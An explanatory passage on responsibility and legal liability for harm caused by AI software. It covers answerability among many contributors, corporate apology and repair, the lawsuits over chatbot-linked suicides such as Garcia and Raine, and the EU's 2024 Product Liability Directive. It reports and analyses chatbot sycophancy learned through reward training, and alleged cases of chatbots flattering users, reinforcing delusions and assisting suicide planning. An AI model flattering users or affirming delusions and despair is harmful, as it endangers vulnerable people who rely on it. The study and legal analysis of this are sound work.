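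Strict answerability, when applied to AI, makes too many people responsible instead of too few. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tires that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tires would have caused the crash alone, and neither person was careless. Both must still answer for it, as must any testers, designers, safety consultants and regulators who contributed. None of them can avoid answering because others were also involved, although those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer.

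Kiener sees a dilemma here. Nobody can hold so many people answerable in practice, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Suppose 40 people contributed to the crash, and each writes to the injured passenger to say they took every reasonable care. All 40 have answered, but the software still classifies fog as a clear road. Each person can explain their own part alone, but correcting the car takes coordination that perhaps none of them has the authority to order.

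The second half of the dilemma is less serious than it looks. It would be unjust to blame one of the 40 for what they all did, but the company can fairly pick one to answer the passenger's questions and get the software corrected, as long as that person has access to the records and the power to change the product. Kiener suggests that a person who takes responsibility voluntarily makes it fair for others to single them out. A company could ensure this by appointing that person before the launch.

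If a collective can be responsible, as *Uncovering the gap* allows, holding the company responsible is a better way to get something done than holding any individual responsible, because the company can instruct its staff and will still exist after they leave.

Strict answerability also leaves out people who ought to act. In another of Kiener's examples, Dan's settings make the car accelerate, but if they had not, a defect in Carol's backup system would have done so. Only Dan must answer for the crash, because the defect in Carol's system did not cause it. That seems right for this crash, but the defect could cause another. The duty to make changes should therefore extend to anyone who discovers a danger they can remove.

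### Whether a company can regret anything

A company has no feelings of its own, so it cannot feel agent-regret, although its employees can. The company can still have a duty to do what a person who felt agent-regret would try to do.

Williams's test for agent-regret is whether the driver would still feel uneasy if he knew that an insurer had already compensated the child's family. If he would not, he cared only that the family should not bear the loss. Many companies would fail this test, since they close the file when the insurer has paid. Agent-regret makes the driver go over the accident again and want to do something for the parents. A company needs procedures to produce a similar response, such as a review of every serious injury even when nobody sues, and a rule that a senior manager meets the family.

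Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, doubt that procedures can fully replace feelings. They regard the usual worry about AI, that nobody can understand or control it, as a "red herring". People often cannot say why they acted as they did, and invent reasons when asked, yet we hold each other responsible all the time. They argue that this is justified because it makes people more responsible in the future. Holding people responsible works because they are vulnerable to our anger and to their own shame.

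Vallor and Vierkant compare two wrong diagnoses, each of which leaves a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a doctor misses the disease and can't explain why, even in hindsight. She must plainly answer for the mistake, and the patient's distress may make her check her guesses with a colleague next time. In the second, an automated system makes the mistake. A medical professional checks samples of its results as part of a team but never meets the patients, so neither she nor the patient knows whether she should answer for it. But if a single doctor had invented, built and deployed the same system, she would clearly have to answer for it, however opaque it was. The difficulty therefore comes from dividing the work, and Vallor and Vierkant note that corporations pose much the same problem.

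They call the result a vulnerability gap. The patient is vulnerable to the system, but nobody behind the system is exposed to the patient. Having a person at the front desk does not help if that person is powerless. An airline agent may only be able to point a stranded passenger to an app. She is exposed to the passenger's anger but did not cause the problem and can't fix it, so nobody learns anything from the anger.

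This explains well why dealing with large institutions can be so maddening, but the imbalance is not the whole problem. Companies are vulnerable to lawsuits, regulators and lost customers, and fear of these may get a dangerous product changed faster than a patient's tears would. Shame can also backfire, because a doctor who dreads a patient's anger has a reason to hide an error. Still, a fine gives the patient no one to talk to. Vallor and Vierkant think even a sincere "We are very sorry" is often insufficient if the speaker can do nothing more, and they admit they have no complete solution. Sending the patient's complaint to someone with the power to act on it would be part of one.

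### What an injured person can demand

In the insulin service example from the comparison of negligence with strict liability, the company is not negligent if it pays for nurses' calls but not for home visits. With the calls, about eight patients a year still suffer a serious overdose.

The company's position is worse than the lorry driver's in one respect. He had no reason to expect to kill anyone, whereas the company expected eight overdoses and eight occurred. Calling the overdose a freak accident would therefore mislead a patient. An honest explanation would include the dose, the readings that led to it, the expected number of overdoses and the reason for not paying for visits.

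The patient can also expect an apology. It should acknowledge that the company's service caused the injury, without confessing to carelessness that did not occur. "Our system gave you too much insulin, and we are sorry" admits only what the records already show, though the company's lawyers may worry that any apology will sound like an admission of fault.

The form repair should take depends on who caused the harm. The driver might owe the parents his time and his evidence at an inquest, but it would be cruel to bankrupt him. The company chose a continuing risk and profits from it, so it has a much stronger duty to pay. Zellentin thinks societies should decide in advance how to encourage innovation without leaving the victims of its side effects to cope alone. One way is a public fund, like New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, which pays injured people without requiring them to sue.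 In *Tort Liability and Taking Responsibility* (2014), Enoch asks whether anything would be morally missing if such a fund replaced liability altogether, and gives a "very qualified and tentative" yes. Even if a fund paid a patient's bills, the company would still owe the patient an explanation and an apology.

It makes little sense to demand change from the driver, who did everything right. The company has several overdoses a year to learn from, so its patients can insist that it study those cases. They can't insist on home visits for everyone, since the cost would be out of proportion to the benefit. But suppose the company found that most of the overdoses happened in the week after a patient came home from hospital. Visiting only those patients might be cheap, and the company would no longer be blameless if it refused.

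## Chatbots and users in crisis: Garcia, Raine and the suits of 2026

A chatbot is weakly agentic, like a social media feed, but it writes what its users read instead of choosing among other people's posts. Since 2024, American families have sued chatbot makers after relatives died by suicide or became delusional. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held a chatbot maker liable for a user's death or mental illness, so most of the families' claims are still allegations.

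### How a chatbot learns to agree

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it on people's judgments. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second program, called a reward model, learns to score replies so that its scores predict those choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

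1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

Suppose a man writes that his neighbors are sending him signals by the way they park. One reply takes the idea seriously, and another gently doubts it. If people prefer the first reply 60 percent of the time, it scores about 0.4 higher. In a simplified model, training multiplies the odds of giving that reply by e^(0.4/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the chatbot's original behavior. If β is 0.1, a chatbot that originally gave the two replies equally often will give the first about 98 percent of the time.

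Nobody in this process wants to make the man ill. The raters may have thought the agreeable reply was kinder, and it probably is for most people who want a sympathetic answer, but the score doesn't account for his health. Each reply also depends on the earlier conversation, so once the chatbot has agreed with his theory, it is more likely to build on it. It can also agree with and build on someone's statement that their life is hopeless.

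Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found it in all five chatbots tested, and found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with the user's mistake to a correct one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reported that 11 models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In its experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering replies made participants less willing to repair a quarrel, but they rated those replies more highly and trusted them more. A company that relies on ratings will therefore learn that users like agreement long before it learns of the harm.

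In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model conspicuously flattering. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the influence of the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the other tests looked good and OpenAI went ahead. It withdrew the update within days.

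### The evidence on vulnerable users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its more than 800 million weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is over a million people a week (TechBriefly, *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, 2025). A similar share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and hundreds of thousands showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI has therefore known since then, at the latest, roughly how many people in danger use ChatGPT. The figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since any group that large includes many suicidal people.

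OpenAI published the estimate along with improvements to the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of acceptable responses in tests rose from 77 to 91 percent for suicide and from 27 to 92 percent for psychosis. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that its testers deliberately chose difficult cases, so the results don't show that 9 percent of suicidal users get a bad answer. But if even 1 percent of 1.2 million people got one, that would be 12,000 people a week.

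A RAND Corporation study tested how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude respond to questions about suicide and concluded that all three needed "further refinement" (Fortune, 2025). Clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each of 30 questions, and the researchers then asked each chatbot every question 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions, but they did not reliably distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk. The study used single questions, whereas most of the lawsuits concern conversations that lasted for months.

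There is less evidence on whether good answers help people. The best evidence of benefit comes from *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Michael Heinz and colleagues, 2025), which tested Therabot, a chatbot that clinicians and researchers built for therapy. The trial included 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the others waited. Among depressed participants who used it, symptoms fell by 51 percent on average, a much larger improvement than in the waiting group. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times because they feared for someone's safety and 13 times to correct the chatbot. The results are encouraging for supervised therapy programs, but they are limited evidence of what happens when a depressed person talks to ChatGPT without supervision.

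Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and randomly assigned whether each person used text or voice and what they talked about. People who spent more time with it ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

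The Danish psychiatrists Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 for whom a chatbot might have made things worse, most often by reinforcing a delusion. The true number could be much higher, because doctors rarely ask about chatbots, or lower, because a delusional person will find confirmation in many places. The researchers also found patients who used chatbots constructively.

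Nobody yet knows whether chatbots, on average, help people in crisis more than they harm them. A company doesn't need to know this before it takes precautions, just as the electricity board in Haley didn't need to know how many blind people would pass its trench.

### Garcia and the question of whether an app is a product

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long, intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that he had become addicted to a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character and that its replies had encouraged him to die.

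In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether the law would provide a remedy, so she made no finding about why Garcia's son died. She ruled that the app was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app itself and not from ideas or expressions within it. One defect Garcia alleged was a failure to check users' ages. The judge also held that the company had a duty of care because it released an app that created a foreseeable risk and could control that risk.

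A US federal appeals court drew a similar line in 1991, when it held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not strictly liable to readers who had relied on it, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that product liability covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. A chatbot expresses ideas, as the encyclopedia did, but like an instrument it also has controls and settings and responds to what its user does.

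In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that the distinction makes no sense for apps, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it says, and because design choices are themselves a form of expression. He is right about sycophancy, which is a defect in what the chatbot says, but his argument is weaker for other features. A jury could decide, without disapproving of any particular idea, whether the app should have alerted a parent after repeated signs of distress.

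Character Technologies also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, according to a news report republished by the Free Speech Center. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls that unfortunate, and Goldman says that words strung together are speech by definition.

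The critics have the better argument here, but that doesn't mean the company should win. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech group FIRE, notes that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. In 1988, for example, a California court dismissed a claim that an Ozzy Osbourne song had led a 19-year-old to shoot himself. Osbourne could not know who was listening or what state the listener was in. A chatbot receives a distressed boy's messages and writes its replies for him alone. A rule that shields songwriters from liability for harm to unknown listeners therefore needn't protect a company that ignores warnings from a particular user.

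The judge dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the claims against Google proceed, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. According to the complaint, Google had decided in 2021 not to launch an earlier version, and its employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. Goldman observes that a later hearing could have shown that somebody had dealt with those concerns, but the parties settled on undisclosed terms in January 2026, before any such hearing took place.

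### A defendant that may not be able to pay

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that lists high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" as causes. The company plans to sell itself under court supervision. It has more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

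Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims usually have no collateral, so they are paid after lenders who do. If the sale raised only $20 million, injury claimants would get at most 40 cents for each dollar owed, even if every creditor ranked equally, and that is before bankruptcy costs. If successful injury claims added another $50 million to the debt, they would get at most 20 cents. Insurance might increase what they receive, but a buyer will usually try to take the technology without the old liabilities.

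The claims against Google therefore matter a great deal to any family whose case is still open. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Google provided $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that also brought the founders back. If the law lets a rich company take the most valuable parts of a risky business and leave the injured with the remainder, neither negligence nor strict liability will help them much. Compulsory insurance would help, as it would with the insulin company that had only $6 million.

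A coalition of state attorneys general has told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety and users' data. The coalition has reserved the right to object but so far has not opposed a sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Conditions on the sale could protect future users but would not compensate earlier ones.

### Raine and the other California cases

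Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called the case the first of its kind against the company. They allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family and helped him plan his death. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened and the conversations continued. They later alleged intentional misconduct, arguing that OpenAI had relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm.

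If OpenAI did relax those rules, it could have done so because it thought that abruptly ending a conversation would abandon a person in distress, or because it wanted people to keep talking. The first motive may be defensible and the second might amount to recklessness, but neither involves intending anyone's death.

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's suicide. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports its defense that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. The company also attributes any harm partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. Its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related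 litigation* (2025), OpenAI promises to make a genuine effort to understand the facts and to make its case respectfully.

The defense that the use was unforeseeable is weak, because a company that writes a rule against a particular use has foreseen it. A rule in the small print is also unlikely to restrain a suicidal teenager. The 100 referrals are better evidence of care, but they also show that the system repeatedly detected danger, which makes it harder to explain why it did nothing more.

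In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) brought Raine and 11 other cases together in San Francisco, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order covers how courts will manage the cases, not whether OpenAI is liable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases described in the plaintiffs' lawyers' request involved deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. The lawyers blame ChatGPT's sycophancy, human mannerisms, memory for intimate details and constant availability. A widower may value each of these features, so it is hard to call any of them a defect in itself.

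Another case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The complaints allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the suit over Soelberg's suicide while the state case over Adams's death continues, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Courthouse News reports that the judge accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law, but his ruling concerned only which court should hear the case. Unlike the other victims, Adams could not have misused ChatGPT, and her son's agreement to its terms did not bind her.

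More families are suing. In October Tech Justice Law (2026) filed a case over the death of Mathias Habib, who was 15. The complaint alleges that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. If that is true, OpenAI cannot argue that he was already ill. But his family may find it harder to show that the company should have recognized the danger, because bright teenagers who want to discuss whether life has meaning are usually not in crisis.

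### The states' suits

Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI by May 2026. The state sued the company in June. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits through the same outside lawyers, and the complaints share long identical passages.

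*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the eight states' main allegation as deception. The states say OpenAI told parents and the public that its products were safe while whistleblowers and its own staff were warning that they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some of their claims concern autonomous agents.

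A state that sues for deception has to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead people, but it can generally win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. This makes the states' cases easier than the families', but after a state victory the families would still have to prove most of their own cases. New Mexico's verdict against Meta had the same limitation. A state victory might even lead companies to promise less without making their chatbots safer.

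### Ayres and Balkin's proposal

Laws that depend on intention are hard to apply to these conversations. If a person had spent months encouraging Adam Raine to die, a court could ask whether that person wanted him to die. ChatGPT had no such aim, and OpenAI's engineers did not know him. Ayres and Balkin propose that where the law requires an intention, it should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where the law asks about the state of mind of the people behind a program, they propose asking instead whether those people designed, maintained and used it with reasonable care.

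They argue that the usual reasons for considering a speaker's state of mind don't apply to software. A journalist who fears being sued over an honest mistake may censor herself, but a program has no liberty to lose and can't be frightened into silence. Its owner can be frightened, though, and might have the chatbot end every conversation that mentions death, including one with a widow who wants to talk about her husband. That possibility is a reason to count lost conversations as part of the burden of a precaution, but not much of a reason to require proof that somebody meant harm.

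The first remedy goes too far if it extends to criminal law. Some of the families accuse OpenAI of deliberately aiding suicide. Any company whose chatbot has 800 million users can foresee that it will sometimes say something terrible to a suicidal person, so under this presumption almost any such company would have intended it. The presumption would erase Kenneth Simons's distinction between statistical knowledge and knowledge of a particular victim. For compensation, the second remedy is enough, because a careless company would have to pay without being treated as if it had intended to kill.

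Objective standards do not always favor claimants. Ayres and Balkin mention a suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an accused embezzler. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that the company, which had warned users about errors, failed to take reasonable care.

They also hold that replacing a person with a program should not reduce anyone's duty of care. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called this remarkable. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt, just as it would have if an employee had made the mistake.

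This principle works well when it is clear whom the program replaced. Garcia's complaint identified characters labeled "Psychologist" and "Therapist", and a company that offers a therapist should have to meet a therapist's standard or remove the label. ChatGPT is more like a knowledgeable acquaintance, and acquaintances have few legal duties. In 1988 the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. If OpenAI had only a pastor's duties, it could meet them by doing very little.

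But the pastors were accused of failing to prevent a death, while the families say that ChatGPT made one more likely. Ayres and Balkin's other comparison, with a defectively designed product, fits that claim better. Under it, designers must choose training data carefully, test for dangers, install filters and keep improving them, and they are responsible for foreseeable misuse. Ayres and Balkin also say that a warning doesn't excuse a careless design.

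### Which safeguards were reasonable

The right precaution depends on how sure the company can be that someone is in danger. Suppose a detector recognizes 90 percent of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 799 million. These accuracy rates are invented, but at those rates it would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million by mistake, so only about one in eight of the people flagged would be in danger. Sending the police to all of them would be cruel and useless. Showing them a crisis line, or switching to a more careful version of the model, would burden them very little, even if seven in eight don't need it.

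Repeated flags justify stronger measures. If the Raines' figure of 377 flagged messages is correct, the flags could hardly have been a coincidence, and a human reviewer could have read the conversation. The reviewer might have offered to connect an adult user with a counselor. If the user was a child, the company could have alerted a parent, unless the child seemed to be in danger at home. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued, so the controls were evidently feasible and affordable.

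OpenAI's knowledge of the risks changed quickly, so the same omission could be forgivable in one year and negligent in another. Researchers had described sycophancy by 2023, and after Garcia sued in October 2024, every chatbot maker had notice that months of conversation might have contributed to a teenager's death. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and by October it had published its estimate of how many users were at risk. The flattering update of April 2025 came two weeks after Adam Raine died, so it can't have caused his death, but it is relevant to people who became ill afterward.

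National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says that "we couldn't have known" is no longer a winnable argument. That is probably true of anything that happened after October 2025. The earlier cases depend largely on internal documents that no jury has yet seen, particularly on whether they show that anyone tested long conversations before the release. A company that designed a product for long conversations but tested only single messages would have little excuse for not knowing what happened in those conversations.

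OpenAI has a stronger defense where a user kills other people without clearly announcing the plan. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. Whether this defense succeeds should depend on what he wrote to ChatGPT. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers her response to OpenAI's separate free-speech argument.

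### Whether a user's own act breaks the chain

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that broke the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. They made exceptions when the wrong had caused a mental illness that led to the suicide, or when the defendant had a duty to protect the person from himself. In Reeves v Commissioner of Police (1999), a prisoner hanged himself after officers who knew he was a suicide risk left a hatch in his cell door open. The House of Lords rejected the police's argument that his own deliberate act had caused his death, because they had a duty to guard against that very act. The Lords halved the damages because he shared the responsibility.

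The reasoning in Reeves applies to OpenAI only if the company had a duty to protect its users from suicide. A jailer has complete control over a prisoner, while a chatbot user can close the app. But OpenAI presents its product as safe for teenagers, and its software detects some users who are in danger. A duty to take simple precautions for those users seems fair, even if a duty to prevent every suicide would not be. The defense that the user made an independent choice is even weaker when the user was deluded. If a chatbot helped persuade a man that his mother was plotting against him, it is odd to treat what he did next as independent.

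The claimant must still show that the chatbot made a difference. Suppose heavy chatbot use raises the risk of suicide by half. Two of every three suicides among heavy users would then have happened anyway, so on the statistics alone, the chatbot probably did not cause a given death. The risk would have to more than double before statistics alone could support the family's claim, so the conversations themselves will probably matter most. They can show whether the person was getting better until the chatbot intervened, or had already decided and was looking for someone to talk to.

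*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend mainly on causation. In California, as in K.G.M.'s case against Meta, the company's conduct need only have been a substantial factor in the harm, so a history of depression doesn't defeat a claim.

### What a claimant must prove

The families usually sue in both negligence and strict liability. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, alleges defective design and failure to warn under each theory. The main differences between the two theories under California law are as follows.

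| Issue | Negligence | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Product or service | Makes no difference | The claimant must show that the chatbot is a product |
| Design | A reasonable company would have designed it more safely | It was less safe than ordinary users expect, or its risks outweigh its benefits |
| Who must prove the balance of risks and benefits | The claimant | The company, once the claimant shows that the design caused the harm |
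| Warnings | A reasonable company would have warned | Science had made the risk known or knowable, and ordinary users would not recognize it |
| Causation | Substantial factor | Substantial factor |
| The user's own fault | Reduces the award | Reduces the award |

Under strict liability, the Raines would not have to prove what a careful AI company would have done in 2024 and 2025, when the industry had few settled practices. OpenAI would have to show the benefits of a design that its own engineers only partly understand. The company could point to users whom ChatGPT comforted or persuaded to get help, but the relevant comparison is with a safer version of ChatGPT, which might have helped most of them too.

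The rules of evidence also differ. In negligence cases, California courts do not let juries treat later improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, because that might discourage companies from improving their products. The state's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that this rule does not apply to strict liability, so families could use the parental controls and the improvements of October 2025 to show that a safer design was possible.

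All this depends on whether ChatGPT is a product. If the courts accept OpenAI's description of it as a "software based service", only the claims in the left-hand column survive. It would be strange for a family's rights to depend on that label, since the boy would have read the same words on the same phone either way. American judges may take years to settle the question, which the European Union has already answered by statute.

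## The European Union's Product Liability Directive: liability without fault for software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, defines "product" to include software. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software counted. An injured person must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

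The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) adds that AI systems are software, and that software is covered whether it runs on a customer's phone or on the company's servers. A free app is also covered if the company supplies it commercially. Hobbyists who share open-source code are exempt, but a company that builds their code into a commercial product is liable for defects in that code.

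The Directive does not count information as a product, so it doesn't cover the content of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The column should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. It seems more accurate to treat a chatbot's replies as something the software does, like the doses that an insulin program calculates, but the chatbot's maker could argue that they are information, and no court has yet decided this under the Directive.

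### When the new rules begin

The original text covered products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, while the old directive covered products from before that date. Neither would have covered a product launched on December 9 itself. In May 2026 a correction changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026", which closed the gap.

Apps that were already on the market stay under the old rules unless the company substantially modifies them. An update can be a substantial modification, and so can changes an AI system makes to itself by learning. Replacing the language model behind an old chatbot would probably bring it under the new rules if the change made the chatbot riskier in a way the company had not foreseen in its original risk assessment.

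Each country must also pass its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and that twelve other countries had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A directive normally binds private companies only through national law, so people injured in a country that misses the deadline may at first have to rely on the old rules.

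### What makes software defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what the victim believed. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people will foreseeably use the product, whether it can keep learning after its release, and the specific needs of its intended users.

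The last of these makes users' vulnerability part of the test. If a company sells a companion app to lonely people, the app has to be safe for them, and the company can't defend it by showing that it didn't harm users with plenty of friends. The company would also struggle to avoid liability by writing "for healthy adults only" in its terms, because foreseeable use includes some misuse. The preamble gives children's behavior as an example and adds that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

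The preamble also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. In Matthias's example of the robot dog that learned to gallop and ran into a child, the manufacturer would therefore have trouble using the dog's learning as a defense, even if nobody deserved blame.

Liability under the Directive is strict, but the test of defect requires some judgment about what is reasonable. A sharp kitchen knife is dangerous but not defective, because nobody is entitled to expect a blunt one. The Directive does not mention the cost of precautions, but it is hard to decide what safety people are entitled to expect from an app without asking whether a safer design was feasible. That question is close to the comparison Judge Hand made in Carroll Towing, except that the court judges the product and not the company's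 conduct. If careful testers miss a serious bug, the company may have a good defense to a negligence claim but still have to pay under the Directive.

Under the simple form of strict liability that Shavell modeled, the company running the insulin service pays all eight patients who suffer an overdose each year despite the nurses' calls. Under the Directive, the patients would first have to show that the dosing program was defective. They might well succeed, because people may expect a great deal from medical devices that keep them alive. But if a court decided that no dosing program could reasonably do better, the patients would bear the $4 million loss themselves, as they would under negligence.

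### How a claimant can prove a defect

Companies usually have most of the evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in a form that a layperson can understand. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them.

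The Directive also tells courts to presume some facts unless the company disproves them.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
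| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The presumption in the last row is the most useful for AI. A claimant doesn't have to explain how a neural network works, or even how its workings make the case hard to prove. The claimant must still show that the defect or causal link is likely, but this is a lower standard than the high degree of probability that national courts often require. If a court normally needed to be 90 percent sure and the evidence made it only 65 percent sure (courts don't really use such figures), the claimant would lose without the presumption and win with it, unless the company rebutted it.

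The presumption does not help a claimant if the product probably didn't cause the harm, so statistics showing that heavy chatbot use raised the risk of suicide by 50% would not be enough on their own.

The presumption based on safety rules will be weaker at first than the drafters expected. The EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI systems in advance, imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on several categories of high-risk system. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027. Until then, a claimant can hardly rely on a breach of them.

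### Updates and undiscoverable defects

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It can't use this defense if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering is the sort of change this rule would cover if it happened today. The Directive doesn't require companies to provide updates, but they may have to pay for the harm if they don't. If a user carelessly fails to install an update, a court can reduce the compensation.

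A company can also escape liability under the development risk defense by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the company's own ignorance is irrelevant. The Directive lets countries drop the defense in some circumstances. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

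If a company can foresee a tendency without foreseeing each result, the defense can be reconciled with the rule that manufacturers remain liable for unexpected behavior. A chatbot maker can't predict what its program will tell a particular user, but it can run thousands of long conversations and measure how often the program encourages a delusion. The defense should succeed only if no available test would have revealed the tendency. It also gets weaker with time, because under the preamble it depends on what was discoverable during the whole period in which the company controlled the product. A company that can still update its app should therefore keep up with the research.

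### A claim over a companion app

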